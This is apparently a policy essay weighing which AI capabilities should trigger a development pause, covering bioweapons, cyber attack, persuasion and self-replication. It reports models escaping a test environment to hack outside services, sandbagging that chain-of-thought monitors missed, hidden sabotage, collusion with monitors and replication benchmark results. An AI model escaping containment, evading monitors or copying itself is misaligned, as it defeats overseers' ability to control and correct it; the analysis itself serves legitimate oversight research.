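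| New weapons | Only if states can steal the weights | Yes, through theft | Perhaps: Mythos 5 was already a close call | No: small expert panels decide, and Anthropic reworded it in 2026 | More, but at the expense of later medical research |

The new-weapons threshold does worst on resistance to redefinition. Anthropic changed the wording in May 2026, and in June it decided that Mythos 5, its closest case so far, did not meet the threshold. Nothing suggests that the old wording would have led to a different decision, but rivals taking part in a hold could hardly accept such a close decision from the company that had just rewritten the definition.

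A hold that began at the new-weapons threshold would also miss some of the danger. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could already give significant help to well-resourced attackers. The hold would leave that model in use, and attackers would still have reason to steal its weights.

For biology, then, requiring developers to secure the model makes more sense than an automatic stop. Before training a model that might cross the new-weapons threshold, a developer should have to show outsiders that it can keep the weights from state hackers and limit the strongest biological abilities to vetted users. A developer that cannot show this should not train the model. If none of the leading developers can, they would all have to pause such training until their security is good enough.

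## Should cyber attack capability set the stop?

Cyber attack is the only one of the five abilities whose published threshold has helped to slow the training of a frontier model. In August 2026 OpenAI held back parts of its work on Astra because the model might have crossed the company's Critical line for hacking, then released it less than four weeks later. This is the best evidence available on what a cyber trigger does in practice, but it is hard to interpret because OpenAI's own models had broken into another company's systems only weeks earlier.

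### OpenAI's Critical threshold

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about and so haven't fixed. A hardened system is one whose owners have added extra protections. OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems that people actually use, and build working exploits for them, all without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

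The High threshold is lower. A model reaches it by removing bottlenecks on hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets.

OpenAI worries that a single attacker could use a Critical model to hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists three catastrophes the company plans for: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions. OpenAI also plans for harmful attacks that the model starts without anyone asking.

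OpenAI promises to halt development at the Critical threshold only until it has specified suitable safeguards. It also writes the standards for those safeguards, so it decides when the halt ends.

### What OpenAI paused in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company's response to the breach then overlapped with its response to the Astra finding:

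| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July breach | Paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed them one by one |
| After the July breach | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
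| 18 August | Reported the two-week pause and said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra was Critical, while still holding back some smaller experimental runs |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

The breach, rather than the threshold, seems to have caused the two-week pause. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense on 18 August, so it probably began by 4 August, before the company reached a conclusion about Astra. On 1 September OpenAI wrote that it had paused this training after the breach to harden its infrastructure. It had earlier told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and some of them may well have been under way already. Still, better isolation and tighter network controls are the changes one would expect just after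 a company's models escaped onto the internet.

The threshold itself led OpenAI to tighten its controls because of the 7 August finding. OpenAI began to monitor all use of Astra with tools, having previously required monitoring only for training and evaluations. It also extended the strict security rules that had delayed many Astra workloads to cover all its other cyber research.

The hold on the largest run is harder to attribute. OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment, meaning that its models behave as intended and respond to oversight, and a more secure place to train them. The breach and the Astra finding were both good reasons for that. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Sam Altman gave a third reason, which was that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

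So the threshold contributed to the slowdown, but nobody can say how much OpenAI would have paused without the breach. Going by the dates, I would give the threshold some of the credit for the large run, but not all of it.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise to halt?

On a lenient reading, it did. The duty to halt applies once a model has reached Critical. OpenAI did not conclude that Astra had reached Critical until 1 September, and by then the company had described its safeguards and judged them good enough for release.

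But OpenAI never fully halted development. Astra training and evaluations that met the new security rules continued throughout August. The company had paused its largest run, but restarted it four days before announcing that the threshold had been crossed. The 2025 framework also calls for extra safeguards during development on models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical, and Astra met that condition by 7 August at the latest.

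In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models became Critical. On 18 August it was still rewriting the framework, and it assessed and released Astra under the existing version. OpenAI says that an internal report on the safeguards informed the release decision, and that it published a summary without details that might help attackers. Outsiders can therefore read about many of the protections but have no published Critical standard to compare them with.

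The promise was loose enough to allow this, so I would not call it broken. That looseness would be a serious defect in a pause agreed among rivals.

### What the safeguards cost, and how well they work

OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes roughly 20% as much compute as running it. Detectors that use little compute inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators that use more. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

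The company also reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from rebuilding its environments, but gives no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing for its investigation of the breach probably cost $4 million to $15 million. These costs are far below those of a hold.

The protections improved a lot on OpenAI's own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into harmful hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the breach, to see whether a model stuck on a hard hacking task would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. Sol, without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that having no failures in such tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere, partly because models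 can sometimes tell that they are being tested.

The results on monitoring are more worrying. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. In one experiment, researchers told the models to do badly on purpose on a quiz about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that models of Astra's class could evade this kind of monitoring under adversarial conditions.

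The UK's AI Security Institute found two reasons why Astra might be able to escape monitors. Astra controls what it writes in its chain of thought much better than Sol does, following the testers' restrictions in 93% of samples compared with Sol's 48%. It can also solve longer competition mathematics problems without any written reasoning. Its time horizon on these problems was about 31 minutes, meaning that it solves half of the problems that take a skilled person that long. Sol's was less than four minutes. The institute did not test whether Astra does escape monitors, and it thinks the 31 minutes may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training.

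Monitors that can also see a model's actions do better. In OpenAI's tests, they caught every case in which Astra, on instruction, attacked the decoy infrastructure. But they missed some of the sabotage that researchers asked Astra to hide inside ordinary programming work. For now the evidence supports monitoring as an alternative to stopping, but it also suggests that monitoring gets weaker as models improve. A developer that relies on monitoring should therefore have to show that it still works for each new model.

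### Had a model already crossed the line in July?

In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), Nolan quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who said the unreleased model in the breach looked "awfully like" a Critical one. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of OpenAI's framework led to the same conclusion. If they are right, OpenAI's duty to halt began in July, and the company ignored it for weeks.

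OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about this. It had rated Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach, as High. It later said that Astra, which was not involved, was the first model it had designated Critical.

Johnson also saw that OpenAI could argue the definition was not met. The definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", and the breach may not have included the most severe kind, which gives an attacker control of the core of an operating system. The definition also requires "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI has never said how many that is.

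The evidence on Astra shows how widely such words can be interpreted. OpenAI's experts let the model work alone against a hardened browser. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version lacked some of the public browser's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It also took over a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an account with no special privileges.

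Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, got different results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. These results don't contradict the others, since the targets were different. But a company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have relied on Irregular's findings. To its credit, OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, but rivals in a hold could not count on every developer to do the same.

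Outsiders also can't easily check the decisive evidence. Anyone with access to Astra can rerun the public benchmarks, but those are weaker evidence. The model got a perfect score on one of them, which OpenAI suspects is partly due to old flaws memorized from its training data. The attacks on the browser and the operating system are more convincing, but OpenAI is withholding the names of both products because the flaws may still be unpatched. Any cyber trigger would have this problem, because the best proof that a model has reached the threshold is a set of working attacks that nobody should publish.

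### Anthropic has no cyber threshold

Anthropic's current policy sets four thresholds. Two concern biological and chemical weapons, and the other two concern sabotage by misaligned AI systems and the automation of research. None is for cyber attack, although a model that hacked its own developer could fall under the sabotage threshold.

Anthropic's policy gives no specific reason for leaving cyber out. The company says only that it wants to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the 2024 version, the company wrote then that cyber operations "require significant investigation". Anthropic still assesses cyber risks. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an outside summary, lists them among the threats considered under the 2026 policy, which Anthropic first applied to Claude Mythos Preview. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's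 Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic was working on new benchmarks for the latest cyber capabilities.

Anthropic has restricted who can use Mythos. Its November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes two versions of the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

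While OpenAI was pausing in August, Anthropic said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after staff accidentally left them connected to the internet. Axios notes that, unlike OpenAI's models, they did not technically escape. I find that distinction less reassuring than Anthropic seems to. The two companies had similar problems at about the same time, but only OpenAI slowed down. A shared cyber trigger would first need a definition that both companies accept, and one of them currently has none.

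### Do better models help attackers or defenders more?

Defenders can use a model's ability to find software flaws in a way that has no close equivalent in biology. A model that can find a flaw in a browser can find it for the people who maintain the browser. After its tests, OpenAI had Astra write reports and patches for the flaws it had discovered and sent the findings to the maintainers. Attackers have the advantage after a patch is written, because somebody has to check it, release it and get it installed on every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one machine without it.

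In October 2026, AI helped security researchers find flaws in PHP, but it also raised fears of faster attacks. PHP is a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October its maintainers issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Word had leaked early, and according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*, many people feared that attackers with AI would act before the fixes were in place. Organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass attacks.

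Defenders found the flaws first and released fixes, so I count this as a modest win for them, though it was an uncomfortable few days. The lack of reported attacks doesn't prove there were none, since a skilled intruder could have gone unnoticed.

Cryptography is harder to repair. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models at each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* does not disclose the algorithms or the methods. The companies told the US government before the announcement, and they see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now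 in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. The Financial Times reported that the discovery does not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

If an algorithm itself is weak, everyone who uses it has to switch to another, because patching one program doesn't fix the algorithm. Anthropic and OpenAI, who know exactly what is wrong and have plenty of engineers, plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027. Hospitals and local governments will presumably take longer.

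A weakness in a cryptographic standard is much easier to fix before the standard is in use. In July Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate for a new digital signature standard. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, and nobody had to replace anything. If AI development had stopped before Mythos Preview, HAWK might have become a standard with the weakness still in it.

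According to The New York Times, the US National Security Agency asked for a narrower stop, in which OpenAI and Anthropic would pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their statement, but they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against attacks built with their models. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser wants careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because no one can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

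Goldwasser's point is stronger against a long silence than against a delay of some months while the most exposed networks change their algorithms. The agency's request also fits the danger better than a general hold would, because it would interrupt the search for new weaknesses without stopping work on medicine or software. The request can't be completely effective, since the companies' general models have the skill and may use it on other tasks, but a general hold couldn't remove that skill from existing models either.

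### A long hold, a short pause or restricted access

OpenAI's two levels compare as follows on the tests for a stopping trigger:

| Threshold | No lesser safeguard is enough | Danger exists before release | Sign comes early enough | Hard to game or redefine | Enough usable capability below the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | No: filters and monitoring have allowed releases | Yes: Sol, rated High, took part in the July breach | No: OpenAI has released such models since February 2026 | Partly: outsiders can rerun benchmarks, but models soon reach the top scores | Less than at Critical |
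| Critical | Not shown so far, though monitoring is getting harder | Yes, through escape or theft | No: the breach came first, and Astra is already past the line | No: too much depends on words such as "hardened" and "many" | About the level of Astra, which OpenAI rated below High in AI self-improvement |

Cyber attack capability is a better candidate than biology in terms of when the danger begins, because measuring it can itself be dangerous. To find out how well a model can hack, testers remove most of its refusals and tell it to hack something. OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its products would have prevented the July breach, but the breach happened in a test without them. A developer therefore needs good containment before it tests whether the model is capable enough to require it.

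That argument justifies stopping until the containment is ready, but not for several years. OpenAI rebuilt enough of its environment to resume most of its paused training within weeks. The known remaining problem is that models are getting better at hiding things from monitors, which would justify a longer stop only if developers could no longer contain their models by other means.

People who favour a long hold can point out that repairs are slow. The world has a great deal of old software that nobody maintains properly, and changing cryptographic algorithms can take years. If new models keep finding flaws faster than people can fix them, each generation adds to the backlog. This argument may be right, but the evidence for it would be mass attacks through flaws that defenders knew about and had no time to fix, and that did not happen in the PHP case.

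A long hold could also make defenders worse off. For the months it takes open-weight models to catch up, defenders can use tools that most attackers don't have. If the leading developers stop, that advantage will shrink until it disappears, unless the makers of open-weight models stop too.

Restricting access uses the same months. At release, OpenAI limited Astra to defensive tasks such as checking code for security and blocked it from writing exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI gave the advanced abilities to a small group of testers and planned to admit more defenders through a vetted programme called Daybreak Blue. But a small group can't repair the whole internet. OpenAI admits that its safeguards will sometimes block legitimate security work, and the maintainer of obscure but widely used software may be the last to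 pass vetting. Access lists also don't prevent a model from escaping or a thief from copying its weights.

Cyber capability therefore justifies a short pause followed by restricted access. When a developer can no longer rule out Critical ability in a model, it should stop training that model further until its containment and monitoring have withstood a serious attack by outsiders. It should then give defenders access well before everyone else, with a longer lead for weaknesses that take long to repair, such as those in cryptography. OpenAI did much of this voluntarily in August, but it also decided by itself when to resume. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length of such efforts will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. Outside testers should have to agree before training resumes.

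## Should persuasion set the stop?

People who worry about persuasive AI have three dangers in mind. A party or a government could use chatbots to shift the political views of millions of people at low cost. A fraudster could use one to manipulate individuals into decisions that harm them. And a model could talk the staff who oversee it into removing its limits. Only the last leads directly to loss of control. The other two are misuse, and almost all the experiments are about them.

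### The cost of changing a vote

Karnofsky would measure his persuasion tripwire by how many people change their vote, or take some other specific action, for each dollar spent.

To test a model, researchers would first use published studies of television advertising and canvassing to estimate what a campaign pays for each vote it changes. An expert in persuasion would then design the best campaign they could around the model, for example a chatbot that learns about each voter and tailors its arguments to them. The researchers would then randomly assign volunteers to the traditional campaign, the AI campaign or a control group, and compare how the groups plan to vote.

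This measure has the advantage that it can include the cost of reaching people. GPT-4's political messages were already about as persuasive as those of professional consultants, according to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), but writing messages is presumably a small part of a campaign's spending. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares chatbots from four companies with a human advocate's video. The video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the conversations could run for more than eight minutes. Which is better value depends largely on the cost of keeping a voter talking for that long.

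### Experiments on political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which later appeared in *Science*, reports the largest experiments. The researchers recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and tested 19 models across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to change their mind, and then rated the statement again. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

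A typical conversation moved people by about 9 points compared with a control group. The most persuasive unmodified model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved them by almost 12. Conversations were more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured what makes a model more persuasive:

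| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| New fine-tuning of GPT-4o by OpenAI between August 2024 and March 2025 | 3.50 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several draft replies (open-weight models) | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.43 |

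The researchers trained a separate model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which draft reply would change a person's mind most. Choosing replies this way took a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Many models of that size can run on a laptop.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the differences in persuasion between the versions tested. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a chatbot with every feature set for maximum persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start, and that almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

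The false claims don't seem to be why people were persuaded. Telling one Llama model to make things up increased its false claims but didn't make it significantly more persuasive. The false claims more likely appear because a model that makes 22 claims in a short conversation runs out of true ones.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly how falsehood affects persuasion. In the study, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. When the models were allowed to lie, they could raise belief in the theory substantially as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after a conversation that promoted the theory. But simply instructing the models to give only accurate information greatly reduced the increase in belief, and later corrections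 reversed it. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracies.

All these effects were measured in people who had agreed to take part in a study. Hackenburg and colleagues think the main obstacle outside a survey is getting people to sit through a long, demanding political conversation. That is a good reason to doubt the influence of political chatbots that voters have to seek out, but it is less reassuring about an assistant that people already use every day for other things.

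Researchers have begun to measure actions as well as opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments in which chatbots that hid their aim tried to get participants to sign real UK petitions.

### Manipulation of individuals

Google DeepMind's researchers distinguish rational persuasion, which gives people facts and reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which bypasses their reasoning, for instance through fear, guilt, false urgency or misleading information.

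*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, which had a hidden goal. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in one version, and in another they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that argued for one side.

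The model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies on public policy when told to, and in 8.8% when not told to. But the extra manipulation usually made no significant difference to what people believed or did. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with smaller changes in belief, and attacks on other groups with larger ones, though the tactics may not have caused these differences.

The subject mattered more. The model was most effective on investments, where it also influenced what people did with a small bonus, and least effective on health. On public policy, it made people more willing than the cards did to sign a petition, but not significantly more willing to donate. Results in India also differed from those in the UK and the US on most measures.

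A manipulation threshold would be hard to write into an agreement because a model could pass a test about supplements in London and fail one about savings in Delhi. The agreement would need many tests and a rule for combining them. Akbulut and colleagues also point out that researchers cannot ethically cause real harm to participants. A study can therefore show that a model changes people's minds, but someone still has to estimate how much harm that would cause outside the study.

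### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google DeepMind added it

When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, it wrote that the risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not say which criteria they failed, but the most likely ones are severity and speed. The company now relies on rules against using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and on investigations of influence operations. It argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and supports technical standards and state laws that help people see where AI content came from.

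Five months later Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", where additional severe harm can reasonably be expected. The company calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

The two companies disagree less than this suggests. Google DeepMind also expects the harm to come slowly and thinks society can defend itself, so it recommends only moderate protection against theft of the model. If a model reached the manipulation threshold, the company would have to judge that its safeguards against misuse were adequate before releasing the model, but not before using it internally or developing it further. So the threshold leads to more testing and safeguards but doesn't require a halt.

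Other developers are split too. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation, while none of Anthropic's four thresholds concerns persuasion. Google DeepMind still uses its own test, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) fully assesses manipulation alongside weapons and cyber attack.

### Could a model talk its overseers round?

Karnofsky worries that a model with its own goals could persuade a company's employees to help it get past security. He presents this as speculative and sees his cost measure partly as an early warning that extreme persuasion is becoming possible.

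The experiments on voters and investors don't tell us much about whether a model could persuade the people who oversee it. Overseers may be harder to persuade because they have been warned about the model, know the subject and have colleagues to consult. But they may also talk to the model every day for months, and will have seen it be right about most things. The tactic that worked best on voters was making many plausible claims, and an engineer with a deadline may not be able to check them all either.

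Companies can still take simple precautions. They can require anyone who has discussed a model's limits with the model to get approval before relaxing them, from a second person who hasn't heard the model's arguments. This works while people make the decisions. It becomes less effective as companies hand the reviewing to other models, which could make the same mistakes or cooperate with the model they are checking.

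Both companies deal with this danger outside their persuasion rules. OpenAI's framework has a research category for models that undermine their own safeguards, including by deceiving people or colluding with the models that monitor them. If a model with that tendency is also High or Critical in a tracked area, OpenAI requires safeguards that work despite it. Google DeepMind has a separate level for models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that the company can't rule out the models seriously undermining human control.

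That seems right, because a model can escape without persuading anyone. The OpenAI agents that got out of their test environment in July did it by hacking. A trigger for loss of control should cover everything a model could use to evade oversight, so a separate trigger for persuasion would add little.

### Persuasion as a trigger

Political persuasion has no obvious stopping point. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, each tenfold increase in training compute added about a point and a half to the persuasive effect, with no sudden jump. A hold could begin at 10 points or at 20, but nobody has shown that democracy can withstand the smaller effect but not the larger.

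A hold would also leave the main methods of making models more persuasive available. Fine-tuning, instructions and choosing between draft replies can raise persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in training compute does, and people can apply all of them to existing models. The agreement could forbid the leading developers to train models for persuasion, but it could not stop someone else from doing so with a small open-weight model and tens of thousands of recorded conversations that show which replies change minds.

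Some existing models may already be past a reasonable stopping point for persuasion. Gemini 3 Pro changed both beliefs and behaviour in Google DeepMind's investment study, which is part of what the company's threshold describes. Evidence of severe harm, the other part, is still missing and would probably appear only after the model had been in wide use for some time.

The three dangers compare as follows on the tests for a stopping trigger:

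| Danger | No lesser safeguard is enough | Danger exists before release | Sign comes early enough | Hard to game or redefine | Enough usable capability below the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political persuasion | No: accuracy rules and corrections help, and a hold would not remove the ability | Little, unless the developer itself campaigns | No: models from 2025 already had large effects | Partly: outsiders can measure cost per vote, but have no agreed limit | No: about the level of 2025 |
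| Manipulation of individuals | No: refusals, fraud controls and consumer law come first | Little | Unclear: it depends on the subject and the country | No: Google DeepMind calls its own wording exploratory | Probably not |
| Persuasion of overseers | Not shown: a second reviewer is far cheaper than a hold | Yes | Unknown | No: it overlaps with other ways to evade oversight | Unknown |

Karnofsky points out that if careful companies forbid using their models for political persuasion, people who break the rules or steal a model gain an advantage over those who don't. If the companies allow it, people with more money or computing power can gain more influence. He thinks that in some cases it may be best to let everyone use the models for persuasion. That would make political competition fairer, but it wouldn't make people's claims more accurate.

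### What if persuasion prevents a hold?

One good reason to worry about persuasion earlier than its direct damage would justify is that people may never decide to stop AI development if AI has already shaped what they believe about it. The change in their beliefs could also be too gradual for anyone to notice. After a cyber attack, by contrast, a society can still look at what happened and decide to stop.

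The developers would be well placed to do this. They have the best models and training methods, and a hold would cost them a great deal of money. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that powerful actors with exclusive access to such methods could gain a large advantage in shaping public opinion. If the effect of the most persuasive chatbot they describe faded at the same rate as GPT-4o's, about 6 of its 16 points would remain after a month. That might be enough to change the majority view on a question that divides the public evenly, and an assistant could repeat the conversation.

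This argument justifies giving persuasion more weight than the company frameworks do. But it is a reason to agree on a hold early, while people can still judge the question for themselves, and to choose a trigger that doesn't depend on a last-minute public debate. Dangerous persuasion would be a poor trigger, because the persuasive models would stay in use throughout the hold, including during any debate about when to end it.

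Governments could provide more direct protection by forbidding developers to use their models to influence opinion on AI regulation, and by giving outside auditors access to the instructions and training behind popular assistants. The auditors could ask each assistant the same questions about a hold before and after every update, check its claims, and compare the answers. The experiment by Costello and colleagues gives some grounds for optimism, since instructing the models to be accurate removed much of their power to mislead. Audits can't cover open-weight models that people run privately, but they would cover the assistants whose owners have the most to lose from a hold.

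## Should the ability to survive and copy itself without humans set the stop?

Filters, audits and access lists depend on people being able to change a model or switch it off. If a model could pay for its own computers, copy itself onto them and keep running, people might no longer be able to do either. Researchers therefore made autonomous replication one of the first dangerous abilities they tested for. Models have become much better at it since then, but OpenAI has given it less weight.

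### What a model would have to do

To survive and copy itself without humans, a model has to earn money, rent computers or break into them, obtain its own weights, install and run them, and keep running while people try to remove it. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) also required it to notice when a plan is failing and try another. They did not require it to steal its weights from its developer, because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful after a leak. An open-weight model can download its own weights, so it doesn't need to steal them.

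Failure at any one step ends the attempt, so a model can be good at every step and still usually fail. If it succeeds at each of the five steps 80% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes all five in about a third of its attempts (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At 50% per step, it completes all five in 3% of attempts, and at 95%, in 77%. Steady progress on individual steps can therefore look like a sudden jump in the overall success rate.

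This calculation leaves out second attempts. With two tries at each 80% step, the model would finish 82% of the time. But some mistakes alert a bank or a security team, which rules out a second try. A low success rate is also not very reassuring for a model that runs in millions of sessions, because one surviving copy can make more.

### From red line to research category

Kinniment and colleagues at METR built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave them 12 tasks, ranging from finding a password on a computer to retraining an open model on rented hardware. All the tasks were easier than real replication, and the agents completed only the easiest ones. One agent, told to trick a consenting student into revealing a password, researched a different person with the same name. The researchers concluded that these agents were far from able to replicate, but they would not say the same of the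 next generation.

The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* lists five things that AI should not do, and "Autonomous Replication or Improvement" comes first. The others are power seeking, helping to develop weapons, cyberattacks and deception. Twenty-four experts signed the statement in March 2024 at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. According to *AI Safety in China #13*, they included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying.

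DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development 'red lines'* gives more of the text, which rules out any system that can copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. The limit applies to any system with this ability, even if it never uses it. This is too broad for a stopping trigger because, read literally, it covers any open-weight model that can download its own files and start them on a second computer, even if the owner could delete the copy a minute later.

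OpenAI also treated replication as a main danger at first, as part of a category called Model Autonomy. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports no successes in 100 trials, although the model completed some substeps, such as logging into a remote machine. A few failed runs passed the automatic grader, including one in which the model set up a server that looked right from outside but had no AI model behind it.

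In April 2025 OpenAI split up the category, keeping self-improvement as a main danger and moving replication to its research categories. Its new definition of replication covers models that survive, resist shutdown, gather resources and commit crimes that add up to severe harm, but only if they do so without the abilities OpenAI tracks elsewhere. A model that spread by hacking would therefore mostly count as a cyber danger. This avoids counting the same ability twice, but it leaves OpenAI without a threshold for the whole sequence of steps that makes replication dangerous. OpenAI says it may promote replication to a main category later.

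### Test results since 2025

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the steps separately with a benchmark called RepliBench. Its tasks include passing a bank's identity checks and renting computers from a cloud company. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete the steps in order without anyone noticing.

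*SOCK* (2025), a benchmark that also tests whether copies persist, reported a similar overall score. Eight leading models succeeded in 26 of 40 model-task combinations (65%), but none got past the second level on the benchmark's scales for replication and persistence.

In 2026 researchers began to report that AI agents could complete longer sequences of steps. Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, tested whether agents could break into a computer and start a working copy of a model there. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. A much smaller open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, also reached 33%. The best score a year earlier was about 6%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

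The newest results come from Anthropic. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and stronger models could complete the whole sequence in simplified tests. KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* notes that these tests left out some security steps. The best closed models are well ahead of GLM-5.2, so developers should assume that those models can also complete the sequence in such tests.

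The results are uneven across the steps:

| Step | Results |
|---|---|
| Earning money and obtaining computers | The best areas for leading models on RepliBench in 2025 |
| Obtaining its own weights | Closed models in Palisade's study had no access to theirs |
| Installing a model elsewhere | A weak area on RepliBench in 2025; a year later, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware for Zhou and Freeman |
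| Staying in operation | A weak area on RepliBench in 2025 |
| Several steps in sequence | GLM-5.2 reached all eight target devices in four of five runs and seven in the other |

The figures for GLM-5.2 come from 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Anthropic study. The report adds that the model that GLM-5.2 spread had only 8 billion parameters, far fewer than GLM-5.2 itself. The closed models Palisade tested also copied a different model, Qwen, whose files are public. No leading closed model copied itself in either study. The closed models showed that they could do the technical work, but to copy themselves they would still have to get their own weights out of the developer's systems.

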